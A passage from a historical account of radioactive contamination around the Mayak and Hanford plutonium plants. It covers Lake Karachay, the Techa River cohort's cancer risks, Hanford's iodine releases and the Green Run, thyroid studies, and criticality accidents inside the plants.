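From 1951 the plant also put liquid waste into Lake Karachay, a lake of half a square kilometer on the plant's grounds. By the spring of 1967 part of the lake bed had dried out. Between April 10 and May 15 the wind carried contaminated silt from it as far as 75 kilometers, mostly onto land that the 1957 explosion had already contaminated.

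The dust contained about 600 curies, far less than the other two releases. It fell on an area with 41,500 residents. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments* puts the average external dose at 13 millisieverts for the 4,800 people living closest and 7 for those farther away. According to some popular accounts, 5 million curies blew off the lake and irradiated half a million people. That curie figure is more than 8,000 times the measured fallout, and may come from confusing the total radioactivity in the lake with the amount that blew away.

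Between 1967 and 1971 workers filled in the shallows and replanted the land around the lake, but the plant kept discharging waste into the rest. In 1994 alone it discharged about 1.35 million curies there, half its total discharge into the Techa. The lake has since been filled in completely. All data on exposure outside the plant were still secret in 1967, so the people the dust fell on had no official way to learn their doses.

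Mayak also released about 560,000 curies of iodine-131 into the air, mainly in its first decade. Even the clinic's doctors did not know this. The plant's specialists had assured them that the river waste contained no iodine and that the villagers had no other man-made exposure. The doctors learned otherwise from spoken reports in August 1993, and concluded that they would have to study thyroid disease in the villages again once they had reliable dose estimates.

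### Radiation sickness in the villages

Doctors from Mayak's medical service first examined people in Metlino in the summer of 1951. The following year they diagnosed the first villagers with chronic radiation sickness, which they already knew from the plant's workers. The clinic eventually counted 940 cases along the Techa, though most of these diagnoses were probably wrong.

The doctors had much less information about villagers than about workers. No villager had worn a dosimeter, and few had useful medical records from before the contamination. So the doctors asked villagers how far they lived from the river, whether they drank from it and whether it had flooded their gardens. They could not tell the villagers why they were asking. Kossenko and colleagues write that villagers often described their complaints poorly because they did not understand the purpose of the examinations.

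One family in Metlino shows the difficulty. They lived 50 meters from the river and used it for everything. The doctors diagnosed the mother and two of her children. The mother was losing weight and had a low white blood cell count, but a brain infection in 1942 had also left her with seizures and a weak arm. Her husband, who later proved to have nearly twice as much strontium in his body, had no symptoms and died at 69.

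Other illnesses could produce the same signs as radiation sickness. Brucellosis, an infection people catch from cattle and sheep, was common in the region and causes fatigue and low white cell counts. The doctors recorded it in 149 of the 940 patients. Only 238 had no other recorded illness that a doctor could have mistaken for radiation sickness.

More than half of the diagnoses date from 1955 and 1956. By then most people had stopped drinking from the river and yearly doses had fallen, but the number of examinations had grown. Two new clinics began mass checkups in those years, with staff who had no training in radiation medicine. At one stage, reports listed 1,159 cases, a quarter of everyone examined, including almost two-thirds of the people examined in Metlino. One Moscow institute even diagnosed a woman who lived about 700 kilometers downstream.

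The differences among villages also support this. Asanovo and Nazarovo, where the average bone marrow dose was among the highest on the river, had one case among 1,017 residents. The visiting teams had not examined people there. Zatecha, at the far end of the river, had about an eighth of the dose but 29 cases among 1,265 residents.

Specialists reviewed the diagnoses between 1959 and 1964 and rejected many, including 128 along the Iset, the river the Techa flows into. When Kossenko and colleagues applied stricter criteria to the remaining 940, only 66 met them. They estimated that about 85% of the patients never received as much as 400 milligrays to the bone marrow in one year, roughly the rate at which blood production begins to be impaired. They still kept the diagnosis for all 940, partly for social reasons.

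Sixty-six is also an unreliable count of the real cases. Nobody was looking for radiation sickness in the villages in 1950, and hardly anyone was in 1951, when doses were highest. The teams also missed some heavily exposed places. Some people probably fell ill and then recovered or died without a diagnosis.

The clinic's doctors did not tell patients their diagnoses. In patients' records, they disguised chronic radiation sickness as "ABC," an abbreviation for a vague nervous complaint, or wrote "specific effect" or "st. I," for stage one, which the clinic's staff understood. The first openly published scientific articles on the subject appeared in 1990, almost four decades after the first diagnoses.

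### The Techa River Cohort

Researchers estimate how much cancer the releases caused by comparing villagers who received high doses with those who received low doses, as they do with the plant's workers. They set up the Techa River Cohort between 1967 and 1970 with everyone born before 1950 who had lived in the riverside villages at any time from 1950 to 1952. In 1997 they added people who arrived between 1953 and 1960, which brought the total to about 29,700.

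The researchers estimate each person's dose by combining two calculations. For external radiation, they multiply gamma readings from the riverbank, streets and houses by the time people of each age typically spent in each place. Teenagers spent about twice as long by the river as adults, so they received about twice the dose.

The main evidence of radiation exposure inside the body is the strontium-90 that is still there. Tooth enamel absorbs strontium as it forms in childhood and retains it, so the teeth of people who were small children in 1950 still contain strontium they swallowed then. From 1960, scientists in Chelyabinsk held radiation detectors against villagers' front teeth, and from 1974 they also measured strontium in the whole body. The original intake is then calculated using a model of how bone absorbs and loses strontium. *Eurados review of retrospective dosimetry techniques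 for internal exposures to ionising radiation* reports about 23,500 tooth measurements and 1,200 bone measurements.

These measurements make the dose estimates less dependent on the disputed discharge records, but most people's external dose is still an average for their village and age group. Readings are also missing for 1950, one of the two worst years, so researchers have to work back from later ones.

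Average doses to most organs were modest, around 40 milligrays for people exposed only on the Techa. The bone marrow received several times as much because strontium settles in bone. Researchers found the clearest effect in leukemia, a cancer of the blood-forming cells, as the higher marrow dose would suggest. Most of the extra cases appeared 5 to 20 years after the contamination began.

The table gives the excess relative risk per 100 milligrays. The leukemia figures exclude chronic lymphocytic leukemia, which researchers generally analyze separately because its link to radiation is doubtful. The figures come from two presentations at a 2024 workshop: *Stochastic Effects of Environmental Radiation Exposure in Population Living Near the Mayak* (Krestinina, 2024) and *Mortality and Cancer Incidence in the Techa River and 1957 Accident Cohorts* (Preston, 2024).

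| Cause of death and year of estimate | Deaths | Rise in death rate per 100 milligrays (95% interval) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukemia, 2005 | 49 | 65% (18 to 240) | Krestinina |
| Leukemia, 2021 | 86 | 22% (9 to 45) | Krestinina |
| Solid cancers, 2005 | 1,842 | 9% (2 to 17) | Krestinina |
| Solid cancers, 2013 | 2,303 | 6% (0.4 to 13) | Krestinina |
| Solid cancers, 2024, including people exposed in 1957 | 3,783 | 6% (2 to 11) | Preston |

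The estimates fell partly because follow-up became longer and partly because the researchers revised the doses. One comparison shows the effect of the dose revision alone. With the same 72 leukemia cases, a new dose system raised the estimated average bone marrow dose from 300 to 420 milligrays and cut the estimated risk from 51% to 22% per 100 milligrays. If people received more radiation than researchers had thought, the same number of cancers implies less harm per unit of radiation.

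The average dose in the 2021 leukemia estimate was 278 milligrays, which would raise the leukemia death rate by about 61%. By this rough calculation, radiation would account for about 33 of the 86 deaths, or 38%. An older analysis in *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments* attributes a similar share to radiation, 40% of 50 deaths.

For solid cancers, the average dose in the combined group was 37 milligrays. That implies radiation caused about 80 of the 3,783 solid cancer deaths, with a plausible range of 25 to 145. Most villagers who died of cancer would have died of it without the radiation. This estimate ignores differences in risk by age and covers only deaths the researchers could trace.

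Krestinina reports that researchers had once lost track of half the Techa cohort but later reduced that share to 22%. These losses could bias the results if the missing people differed from the rest in both dose and health. *Solid Cancer Mortality in the Techa River Cohort (1950–2007)* (Schonfeld, Krestinina and colleagues, 2013) concludes that the evidence supports a higher risk of death from solid cancer, but that the size of the effect at low doses remains hard to determine.

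The villagers' results matter beyond the Urals because most estimates of radiation risk come from Japanese atomic bomb survivors, who received their dose almost at once. Many scientists expected the same dose to do less harm if spread over years. *Radiation dose rate effects*, a review of studies of slow exposure, lists a solid cancer mortality risk of 0.6 per gray for the Techa villagers and 0.5 for comparable bomb survivors. These estimates show no sign that slower exposure reduced the risk, but the villagers' interval runs from 0.04 to 1.3, so a large reduction is still possible. For Mayak's workers, the review lists 0.16 for solid cancers other than those of the lung, liver and bone, which plutonium can cause. That is about a third of the corresponding figure for bomb survivors.

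## What did Hanford release, and what were its neighbors told?

Hanford released about 740,000 curies of iodine-131 into the air, somewhat more than Mayak did, and three-quarters of it came out in 1945. Health physicists at the plant secretly measured the iodine in local livestock. The farmers who owned the animals and drank the milk learned how much iodine there had been only after the government made old plant documents public in 1986.

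### Iodine from the stacks

In the 1940s Hanford dissolved its fuel in two separation plants, T and B, and released the iodine gas through 61-meter stacks. Nobody kept a reliable running total, so Heeb (1993), in *Iodine-131 Releases from the Hanford Site, 1944 through 1947*, reconstructed the total from daily records. He used reactor power logs to calculate how much iodine each batch of fuel had contained, and the dates of discharge and dissolving to calculate how much had decayed. To allow for gaps in the records, he ran the calculation 100 times with different plausible values. An earlier estimate for the same years, based on monthly averages, was 406,000 curies. Heeb raised it to 685,000 using plant records found in storage.

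| Period | Iodine-131 released (curies) | Lowest and highest of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| December 1944 | 2,100 | 1,400–3,200 |
| 1945 | 555,000 | 499,000–628,000 |
| 1946 | 96,000 | 87,000–109,000 |
| 1947 | 32,000 | 29,000–36,000 |
| 1948–1972 | about 54,000 | – |

The last row is Gephart's total of 739,000 curies minus Heeb's figures. According to ATSDR, the federal agency that studies toxic exposures, releases after 1947 were minimal except for peaks in December 1949, from a deliberate release called the Green Run, and in May 1951, when the plant ran without some of its filters.

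In an average month of 1945, Hanford released 46,000 curies, more than twice the total ATSDR lists for the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale in Britain.

The main cause of the releases was the short time allowed for fuel to cool. The National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions*, part of a review of the Hanford dose estimates, attributes this to the urgent need for plutonium and says that fuel cooled for "only a few days." That is probably shorter than normal practice, since Heeb gives 30 days or longer.

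The war explains only part of the releases, since half of the iodine released in 1945 came out between September and December, after the war had ended. The worst month was October, with 92,000 curies, two months after the bombing of Nagasaki. The third reactor had started in February, so more fuel was reaching the separation plants late in the year, and the managers evidently did not lengthen the cooling time enough to offset the increase.

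They did so over the next two years. By December 1947 the monthly release was down to 261 curies, about 1/350 of the peak. Hanford was also processing less fuel, because it had shut one reactor in 1946 and was running the other two at lower power. But even a two-thirds cut in fuel would explain only a threefold drop in the release, and about 55 more days of cooling would explain the rest.

This remedy had little effect on production. A longer wait delays the first deliveries of plutonium by the number of days added, but afterward the same amount arrives every month, as long as the storage pools have room.

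By 1949 fuel was commonly cooled for 90 to 100 days, and later for about six months. From 1948 the plant also passed its exhaust through scrubbers and filters, which removed an estimated 90% of the remaining iodine. Daily iodine releases by 1949 were a thousandth of their wartime highs. Advisers had told the new AEC that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate," and the chairman of its working group on stack gases thought the only satisfactory limit for the time being was zero. These details come from the 1995 report of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton set up to investigate secret Cold War research.

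### Herbert Parker's health physicists

Hanford had specialists in radiation safety from the start. Herbert Parker, an English physicist, arrived in July 1944 with a small team that had trained for five months in Tennessee. Parker's Health Instruments Section read more than 170,000 film badges in the first eight months of 1945, according to *Legend and Legacy* (Gerber, 1992), a history written for the site's contractor. DuPont had meant to shrink the section gradually, but in June 1945 the separation plants gave off more iodine than expected, and the section began routine thyroid checks on the workers there. By 1950 the section took up 4% of Hanford's budget and staff.

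Security rules prevented Parker's staff from telling most employees that there was any radioactivity at the plant. The Army's commander at the site, Franklin Matthias, feared that many workers would leave if they became worried about it. The staff therefore enforced strict rules on washing, eating and smoking without fully explaining them. When DuPont proposed a practice evacuation of the construction camp, General Groves refused, saying it would destroy the project's security.

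The secrecy went further outside the fence. In 1946 the plant sent a biologist, Karl Herde, to farms between Toppenish and Benton City to find out how much iodine the animals were taking up. He posed as "Dr. George Herd of the Department of Agriculture" and traveled with two security agents, whom he later called "the best straight faced 'liars' I had ever known." Herde told farmers that he was testing an instrument that measured the health and vigor of animals. All the farmers cooperated, and he held the instrument against each animal's thyroid while the owner was looking elsewhere.

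In 1947 and 1948 Parker's group found a different problem, radioactive particles on the ground around the stacks. Corrosion inside the exhaust system is a likely source. Gerber writes that wartime shortages had forced the builders to use poorer steel, and even earthenware, in some of the fans and ducts, which had to withstand highly corrosive chemicals. In March 1948 the managers moved the planned site of the next separation plant, REDOX, because of studies of where the particles were landing.

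Particles containing radioactive ruthenium later turned up beyond the site boundary, and Hanford scientists tested peaches, apples, corn and other crops for them. In an assessment included in *Aggressive Regionalism*, a University of Washington collection of historical texts, Parker said a particle would at worst harm the skin about as much as a lighted match head. He based this partly on experiments with pigs, and said he would be willing to wear such a particle for a day. His evidence gave some indication of the risk to skin but didn't show what a particle would do in the lungs.

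### The Green Run

On October 7, 1949, the AEC decided to publish a pamphlet about radioactive waste, without any specific numbers, to "dispel and allay possible latent hysteria." Eighteen days later, representatives of the AEC, the Air Force and General Electric met at Hanford and agreed to release a large amount of radioactive gas on purpose.

The Air Force wanted to know how much plutonium the Soviet Union was making. It could already detect bomb tests. Jack Healy, one of Parker's staff, had picked up fallout from the first Soviet bomb on an air filter on a mountain near Hanford. A separation plant gives off iodine and xenon, so detecting these gases might help locate a plant and estimate its output. In trials over the previous winter, an aircraft had detected the gases up to 27 kilometers from the plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. At Hanford, it could detect them only within about three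 kilometers, because the plant was cleaning its exhaust.

For the test, Hanford turned off the scrubbers and dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days. Such fuel was called "green," which gave the test its name. GAO's *Examples of Post World War II Radiation Releases at U.S. Nuclear Sites* (1993), a fact sheet from Congress's auditors, says these conditions were meant to imitate Soviet plants, which American officials presumed to be less efficient or less careful.

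With a half-life of eight days, the fraction of iodine-131 left after *t* days is:

fraction left = (1/2)^(*t*/8)

A quarter of the iodine remains after 16 days, or two half-lives, and about one part in 2,400 remains after 90 days, or 11.25 half-lives. The green fuel therefore held about 600 times as much iodine as it would have after 90 days. Without scrubbers, ten times as much of the iodine could escape, so each ton of fuel released roughly 6,000 times as much as usual.

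The planners set weather conditions for the run: a layer of warm air over cold to keep the plume aloft at a low altitude, no rain or fog, a light to moderate wind from the west or southwest, and strong dilution before the gas reached the ground. The weather on December 2 did not meet these conditions, but the run went ahead.

Participants disagreed about who made that decision. Healy recalled making it himself that evening, without pressure from the Air Force. GAO interviewed two contractor officials who had been responsible for the test. One said the contractor's staff had judged the weather acceptable. The other said the AEC had not wanted to proceed but the Air Force had insisted. Healy's account fits the normal procedure, under which Parker's organization decided each day whether fuel could be processed, but no document establishes who made the decision.

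Workers began dissolving about two tons of fuel at 8 p.m., and the stack released iodine for about 15 hours. The plume stayed over the area for several days before a storm carried it north-northeast. Iodine settled on vegetation across much of eastern Washington and into Oregon.

#### How much came out

The original report on the test recorded a release of 27,800 curies, including 7,800 of iodine-131 and 20,000 of xenon, which is much less hazardous. The planners had predicted about 4,000 curies of iodine. The recorded iodine figure was doubtful, because the main iodine samples had given a result about 100 times too low. The staff had discarded them and based the figure on liquid that had condensed in a sampling pipe.

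Maurice Robkin, a nuclear engineer, therefore started again from the xenon readings. His paper appears in the Technical Steering Panel of the Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction Project's *Source Term Subcommittee*, a report by the outside experts who oversaw the later study of Hanford's doses. Robkin found that the original team had misjudged how strongly its instrument responded to xenon. His corrected total was 16,000 curies of xenon. By his calculation the fuel held 0.8 curies of iodine for each curie of xenon, and about 85% of the iodine escaped:

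16,000 × 0.8 × 0.85 ≈ 11,000 curies of iodine-131

He put the uncertainty at 3,000 curies either way. A document found after he had finished made a figure of about 9,000 curies more likely, with a range of 3,600 to 14,400.

This was probably Hanford's largest single-day release, but in October 1945 the plant had released that much about every three days, on average.

#### What the monitors found

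Many of Hanford's staff measured radioactivity in air, water, plants and animals during the test. The Air Force flew an aircraft through the plume and set up a sampling station in Spokane. A weather balloon went missing, air pumps failed, and heavy local fallout contaminated the instruments. Still, the aircraft detected the gases more than 160 kilometers away.

ACHRE reports readings on plants of up to 400 times the level Hanford then considered safe for livestock over the long term, while the National Park Service's *The Green Run* gives a figure of 600 times for Kennewick. Some animals' thyroids had 80 times the limit. In Richland, iodine on plants reached 16 times the level at which 1990 federal guidance called for keeping food off the market.

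Parker called the risk to people "negligible," but wrote that his organization would "resist a proposed repetition of the tests." The fallout had come close to levels he considered significant, and it had not landed where it was forecast to land. Neither he nor anyone else at Hanford knew that people get most of their iodine dose from milk. Healy later said that Parker would have objected strongly to the test if he had known.

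The Green Run seems to have produced little intelligence. ACHRE found no mention of it in the Air Force's classified histories of atomic intelligence. A 1952 AEC report on how to detect plutonium plants mentions it only in a list of past uses of a certain instrument. The report's evidence on detection came from Hanford's routine surveys.

Nobody warned the public, and the test remained secret for almost four decades. Some downwind residents came to believe they had been test subjects. GAO read the still-classified passages of the test report and found no sign that the test was meant to study effects on people. The National Park Service says the test caused cancer and other long-term illness, but it offers no evidence that separates the test's effects from those of Hanford's other releases, which were about 80 times as large. ACHRE's judgment that the health effects were "quite limited" is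 more plausible.

### The river and the tanks

Hanford's first eight reactors released about 110 million curies of radioactivity into the Columbia River between 1944 and 1971, mostly short-lived material from the cooling water. Gephart puts the daily average in 1963 at 14,500 curies. During the peak period, a typical resident nearby received an extra 0.01 to 0.05 millisieverts a year from the river. Someone who used the river heavily and ate a lot of its fish may have received 0.5 to 1.3, and some Native Americans perhaps ten times as much.

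In 1954 Parker warned that parts of the river might have to be closed to fishing. He and other officials worried about the effect on public relations, and some feared that contamination figures would let outsiders work out how much plutonium Hanford made. The plant did not warn the public about the fish until many years later.

Hanford's underground waste tanks are a slower problem. Of the 177 tanks, 149 have a single steel wall, and by 2003 67 of these had leaked or probably had. Rough estimates of the total leakage run from about 3,800 to 5,700 cubic meters. High Country News (1997) reported a study that put leaks from one group of tanks at 56,000 to 111,000 gallons, compared with an earlier official figure of 10,000. In 2012 the Department of Energy found waste leaking through the inner wall of a newer, double-walled tank, and in 2021 it announced that another of the single-walled tanks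 was leaking into the soil.

Between 1946 and 1958 the plant deliberately discharged at least 450,000 cubic meters of tank waste into the soil to make room for more, roughly a hundred times the volume of the leaks. Some of the contamination moves with the groundwater, and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, reached the river about 20 years after the plant disposed of it. In August 2026 *The Hanford Nuclear Site's Uncertain Future*, a report by the environmental group Columbia Riverkeeper, still listed groundwater beside the river among the main cleanup problems.

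### Doses and thyroid disease

In 1987, the Department of Energy ordered a study of the radiation doses Hanford's neighbors had received. Battelle, which ran the department's laboratory at Hanford, did the work under the direction of an 18-member panel meant to make the results more credible. The panel included experts chosen by university officials, as well as representatives of three states, Native American tribes and the public. Responsibility for the study later moved to the federal health department.

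The researchers linked four computer models. The first calculated how much iodine left the stacks each hour, and the second used weather records to estimate where it landed. The third modeled its path through pasture, cows and crops into food. The last combined these results with a person's age, diet and where they had lived to estimate the dose to their thyroid.

Children received the highest doses, because they drink more milk for their size and have smaller thyroids. At the worst locations, the estimated thyroid dose over a few years was 0.54 to 8.7 grays for a child, compared with 0.1 to 1.5 grays for an adult. The most exposed people lived near Ringold, just east of the site. ATSDR's *More About the Hanford I-131 Releases* identifies children up to five years old in Adams, Benton and Franklin counties as the group with the highest doses.

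Doses like these could cause thyroid cancer, so Congress ordered a separate health study. Scientists at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle ran the Hanford Thyroid Disease Study. They sampled people born between 1940 and 1946 to mothers living in seven counties of eastern Washington, and traced them wherever they had moved. Between 1992 and 1997, doctors examined the thyroids of some 3,440 of them, using ultrasound and blood tests. The researchers also asked about the milk and other food participants had consumed as children, often interviewing their mothers, and used the answers in the dose models. The average estimated dose was about 0.17 grays.

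The study found no increase at higher doses in thyroid cancer, benign nodules, underactive thyroids or any other condition it examined. Many participants had thyroid disease, but it was about as common among those with low doses as among those with high ones.

When the researchers presented their draft results in 1999, they made this finding sound more certain than it was. The National Academies reviewed the study and praised its design, but found that the researchers had overestimated its power to detect an effect. The researchers had not fully allowed for errors in the dose estimates, which relied on models of wind and pasture and on people's memories of milk drinking half a century earlier. Random errors of this kind tend to hide a real effect because they mix highly exposed people with less exposed ones. The study also included only about 20 cases of thyroid cancer.

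The final report of 2002 kept the main finding but acknowledged that it did not rule out harm to some people from Hanford's iodine. A large increase in thyroid disease across the region is unlikely, but the study could have missed a small one, and it cannot show what caused any one person's illness.

Many neighbors were unlikely to believe reassurances from the government. Tom Bailie, a farmer who grew up near the plant, told ACHRE in 1994 about a "death mile" where every family had thyroid problems, handicapped children or cancer. His account doesn't establish what caused those illnesses, and thyroid problems are common everywhere. But ACHRE doubted that any federally funded study could convince people like him after so much secrecy.

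### The comparison with Chernobyl

Popular accounts often say that Hanford and Mayak each released several times as much radioactivity as the Chernobyl reactor did in 1986. Hanford's releases do add up to a very large number, about 142 million curies, but most of it did little harm:

| Material | Where it went | Curies | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manganese-56 | River | roughly 70 million | 2.6 hours |
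| Krypton-85 | Air | 18.5 million | 10.7 years |
| Sodium-24 | River | 12.6 million | 15 hours |
| Argon-41 | Air | about 12 million | 1.8 hours |
| Iodine-131 | Air | 0.74 million | 8 days |

After a day in the river, only about one part in 600 of the manganese is left. Krypton and argon blow away and do not build up in food or the body. Iodine-131 made up 0.5% of the curies but accounted for over 90% of the dose, according to the National Academies' *Hanford Site History*.

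Comparing releases one isotope at a time makes more sense. ATSDR lists 50 million curies of iodine-131 for Chernobyl, nearly 70 times Hanford's total and about 90 times Mayak's. Chernobyl released the iodine over days rather than decades.

Simply adding up the curies in Mayak's discharges into the Techa, the whole contents of the tank that exploded in 1957 and the iodine from the stacks gives about 24 million, less than half of Chernobyl's iodine release alone. The total would reach several Chernobyls only if it included inert gases or the waste that the plant put into Lake Karachay, most of which stayed there.

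Adding up curies can also make a release look less dangerous than it was. The Columbia received at least 35 times as many curies as the Techa, but people along the Techa received far higher doses because they drank from a small river contaminated with strontium-90.

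## What accidents happened inside the plants?

The worst sudden injuries inside the plants came from criticality accidents, in which plutonium or enriched uranium started an unplanned chain reaction within arm's length of the staff. These accidents killed five workers at Mayak and two at American processing plants. Fires at Rocky Flats, a plutonium factory near Denver, led outside scientists to test the soil.

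### How a chain reaction starts by accident

A neutron released in a chain reaction may split another nucleus, disappear into one without splitting it, or escape from the material. Engineers describe the balance with a multiplication factor:

k = neutrons in one generation ÷ neutrons in the generation before

Below 1, the reaction dies out. At 1, the material is critical and the reaction sustains itself. Above 1, it grows.

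Adding plutonium raises k because neutrons have farther to go before they escape. Shape matters because neutrons escape through the surface, so a solution that is safe in a long, narrow pipe can go critical in a barrel. Anything nearby that reflects neutrons back, including bricks, water and human bodies, also raises k. Water mixed with the plutonium slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons split plutonium much more readily. A tank at Mayak went critical with about 840 grams of dissolved plutonium, while a solid ball of 6.2 kilograms at Los Alamos was safe until someone surrounded it with reflectors.

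If k passes 1 by more than a fraction of a percent, the reaction can multiply many times before anyone can move. In a liquid, heat and gas bubbles then push the material apart and stop the reaction, though it may start again when the liquid settles. A typical burst of 10¹⁷ fissions releases about 3 megajoules, roughly what an electric kettle uses in half an hour. The deaths come from the neutrons and gamma rays, and the dose falls sharply with distance. In one accident at Mayak, three people holding a vessel received about 60 grays each, and a colleague 2.5 meters away received about 6.

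### Twenty-two accidents

American and Russian specialists together compiled the fullest record, *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000). It describes 22 unintended chain reactions in processing plants, all but one of them in liquids or slurries.

| Decade | Soviet Union and Russia | United States | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 3 (4 deaths) | 3 (1 death) | 0 |
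| 1960s | 8 (1 death) | 3 (1 death) | 0 |
| 1970s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1980s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1990s | 1 | 0 | 1 (2 deaths) |
| Total | 13 (5 deaths) | 7 (2 deaths) | 2 (2 deaths) |

Mayak had seven of the Soviet accidents and all five of the Soviet deaths. The table leaves out reactors and laboratory experiments, where accidents killed five more people in each country.

### Three deaths at Los Alamos

The first two deaths happened in experiments at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory. Its scientists measured how close a piece of plutonium was to criticality by building up reflectors around it by hand. On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium core when his counters showed that the next brick would take the core past criticality. As he pulled the brick back, it slipped and fell onto the core. He pushed it off, but he had already received a radiation dose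 of about 5 sieverts, and he died 28 days later.

The laboratory did not adopt the obvious rule, a ban on doing this by hand. Nine months later, Louis Slotin used the same core to teach the procedure to Alvin Graves, who was about to replace him, according to Canada's History's *Dr. Louis Slotin and "The Invisible Killer"*. As Slotin lowered a beryllium shell over the core, with only the tip of a screwdriver holding it open, the shell dropped. He received about 21 sieverts and died nine days later. The seven other people in the room received between 0.4 and 3.6 sieverts.

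Production pressure does not explain either death. Japan had announced its surrender a week before the first accident, and the second happened at a demonstration. Los Alamos also had plenty of warning from two accidental bursts earlier in 1945. After Slotin's death it banned hand assembly and built a remote-control facility, which opened in 1947. Hugh Paxton, who worked there for decades, recalled that later bursts harmed nobody because the operators were a quarter of a mile away.

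The laboratory's chemical plant still relied on people following procedures. It recovered plutonium from scraps, and its solutions normally held less than 0.1 gram of plutonium per liter. In December 1958 the staff were emptying tanks for an annual inventory. The rules required them to move the solids from each tank separately and filter them. Instead, they washed solids from two vessels into a third, then pumped what was left into a large treatment tank. Solvent in the mixture drew out the plutonium and floated to the top. The layer it formed held more than 3 kilograms of plutonium and was 203 millimeters thick, just under the 210 millimeters at which it would have gone critical.

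On the afternoon of December 30, Cecil Kelley looked into the tank through a sight glass and switched on the stirrer. The stirring pushed liquid up the walls and thickened the layer in the middle. There was a blue flash. Kelley ran outside, calling out that he was "burning up." Two colleagues suspected an acid burn and took him to a shower. His upper body had received about 120 sieverts. He died of heart failure a day and a half later. Memorial University's *The Los Alamos "Cecil Kelly" Accident, December 1958* attributes the heart failure to the dose to his chest.

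A safety review had covered the plant about a month before Kelley's fatal accident. According to the investigation by Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory (1959), managers already planned to install equipment that depended less on procedures, but not until June and July. They kept the plant running because the old methods had worked for seven and a half years. After Kelley's death, they installed narrow vessels before restarting, and the shutdown lasted about six weeks. No document mentions a production deadline, but the managers evidently could have made the change sooner if they had been willing to stop work.

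### Mayak in 1953, 1958 and 1968

By 1953, Mayak's written rules limited each vessel in the plutonium storage area to 500 grams of plutonium and required operators to leave three of the seven vessels in one row empty. On March 15, 1953, the log showed three vessels over the limit and solution in two that should have been empty. The shift planned to combine the contents of those two in another vessel, for a total of 624 grams, which was already over the limit. But that vessel also held five liters of solution that someone had added without recording it. The actual total was about 840 grams, slightly more than the 825 needed for a chain reaction.

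The liquid foamed and became hot. The two operators had no training in criticality and the building had no alarm, so they did not know what had happened. They moved the solution back, diluted it, finished their shift and told nobody. Two days later one of them fell ill. He had received a radiation dose of about 10 grays. He lost both legs but lived another 35 years.

Production pressure contributed to this accident. The plant had added a second row of vessels because the first could not hold all its plutonium solution, and McLaughlin and colleagues write that nearly all Soviet process vessels at the time were wide, to maximize output. Wide vessels were safe only if operators accurately tracked how much plutonium was in them.

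Mayak was slow to apply the lesson. In April 1957, uranium residue built up in a vessel in another building and went critical, killing one operator and giving five others radiation sickness. That building had no criticality alarm either, and its operators had no training.

This time managers set up a small team to measure how much solution different vessels could safely hold. On January 2, 1958, the first working day after New Year, the team finished a measurement and began draining the vessel into six-liter bottles, as the rules required. This was tedious, and after filling several bottles the team judged that the rest was safe, unbolted the vessel and lifted it to pour out the remaining solution. Tilting the vessel gathered the shallow liquid into a deeper pool, and the bodies of the three people holding it reflected neutrons back in, which set off a chain reaction. All three died within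 six days. The fourth member of the team survived but later went blind. No deadline appears in the record, and the team knew more about criticality than anyone else at the plant. Managers then closed the program, which removed this hazard but also Mayak's own means of measuring safe limits.

By 1960 Mayak had alarms in at least some buildings. One sounded that December after a production engineer put too much plutonium into a vessel and changed the amount in the log from 682 grams to the permitted 400. Nobody received a serious dose.

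The accident of December 10, 1968, also began with an attempt to correct a violation. A sample suggested that a large tank held 480 grams of plutonium, 80 grams over its limit, and a layer of solvent was floating on top. The shift supervisor had two operators draw the solvent through a hose into a glass bottle, then empty the bottle into a 60-liter vessel. The rules prohibited both the improvised equipment and the wide vessel. As one operator emptied the bottle a second time, he saw a flash and felt heat. He ran, and the alarm sent everyone to an underground tunnel. He had received about 7 sieverts, and surgeons later amputated both his legs and a hand.

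The supervisor wanted to go back. The radiation control officer first refused, then went part of the way with him but forbade him to go farther when the readings rose. The supervisor tricked the officer into leaving, entered the room alone and apparently tried to move the vessel or pour its contents toward a floor drain. This set off another burst. He received more than 24 sieverts and died about a month later. Afterward the plant stopped the solvent research that had supplied the extra material.

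McLaughlin and colleagues attribute at least one death, almost certainly this one, to a supervisor's anxiety to get back within the limits before management found out. They recommend policies that encourage staff to report their own mistakes.

Production pressure is explicitly named as a motive in only one Soviet accident, at the Siberian plutonium complex near Tomsk in 1978. An operator in a hurry to move plutonium ingots broke the rules by asking a colleague to help, and they put four ingots in a container meant for one. The operator lost both arms to the elbow. In most other cases, production pressure is easier to see in the choice of equipment than in what people did on the day.

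### Did one plant learn from another?

American plants shared some classified information with each other. The report on Kelley's death uses measurements from a secret 1952 Hanford study. Los Alamos published the Kelley report within eight weeks, and anyone could buy it for 50 cents. But publication was not standard practice. *Los Alamos National Laboratory*, Trinity Atomic Web Site's catalog of documents, gives November 1995 as the public release date for a 1951 study of another accidental burst at the laboratory.

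Managers did not always act on the lesson, even after it was shared. In 1962 a tank at Hanford went critical in a pilot plant that the site had turned over to full production. Three workers received significant doses, the highest 1.1 sieverts. Hanford's managers had already approved a safer replacement but kept using the old plant, as managers at Los Alamos had. They never reopened the old plant after the accident.

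The two countries shared almost no information about these accidents. American and Russian specialists began comparing their records only in the 1990s, and the 2000 review is the only detailed account available of most of the Russian accidents. Plutonium or uranium that had built up unnoticed in solvent caused accidents at Los Alamos in 1958, near Tomsk in 1963, at Mayak in 1968 and at Windscale in Britain in 1970. The Los Alamos report had been on sale since 1959, so secrecy alone cannot explain why the same hazard kept causing accidents.

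Even so, the accident rate fell in both countries at about the same time, from around one a year in each country around 1960 to about one every ten years after the mid-1960s. McLaughlin and colleagues credit safety specialists, better data and narrower vessels. By 1968 the Soviet Union had replaced more than 95% of its wide vessels. Each country seems to have learned mainly from its own accidents.

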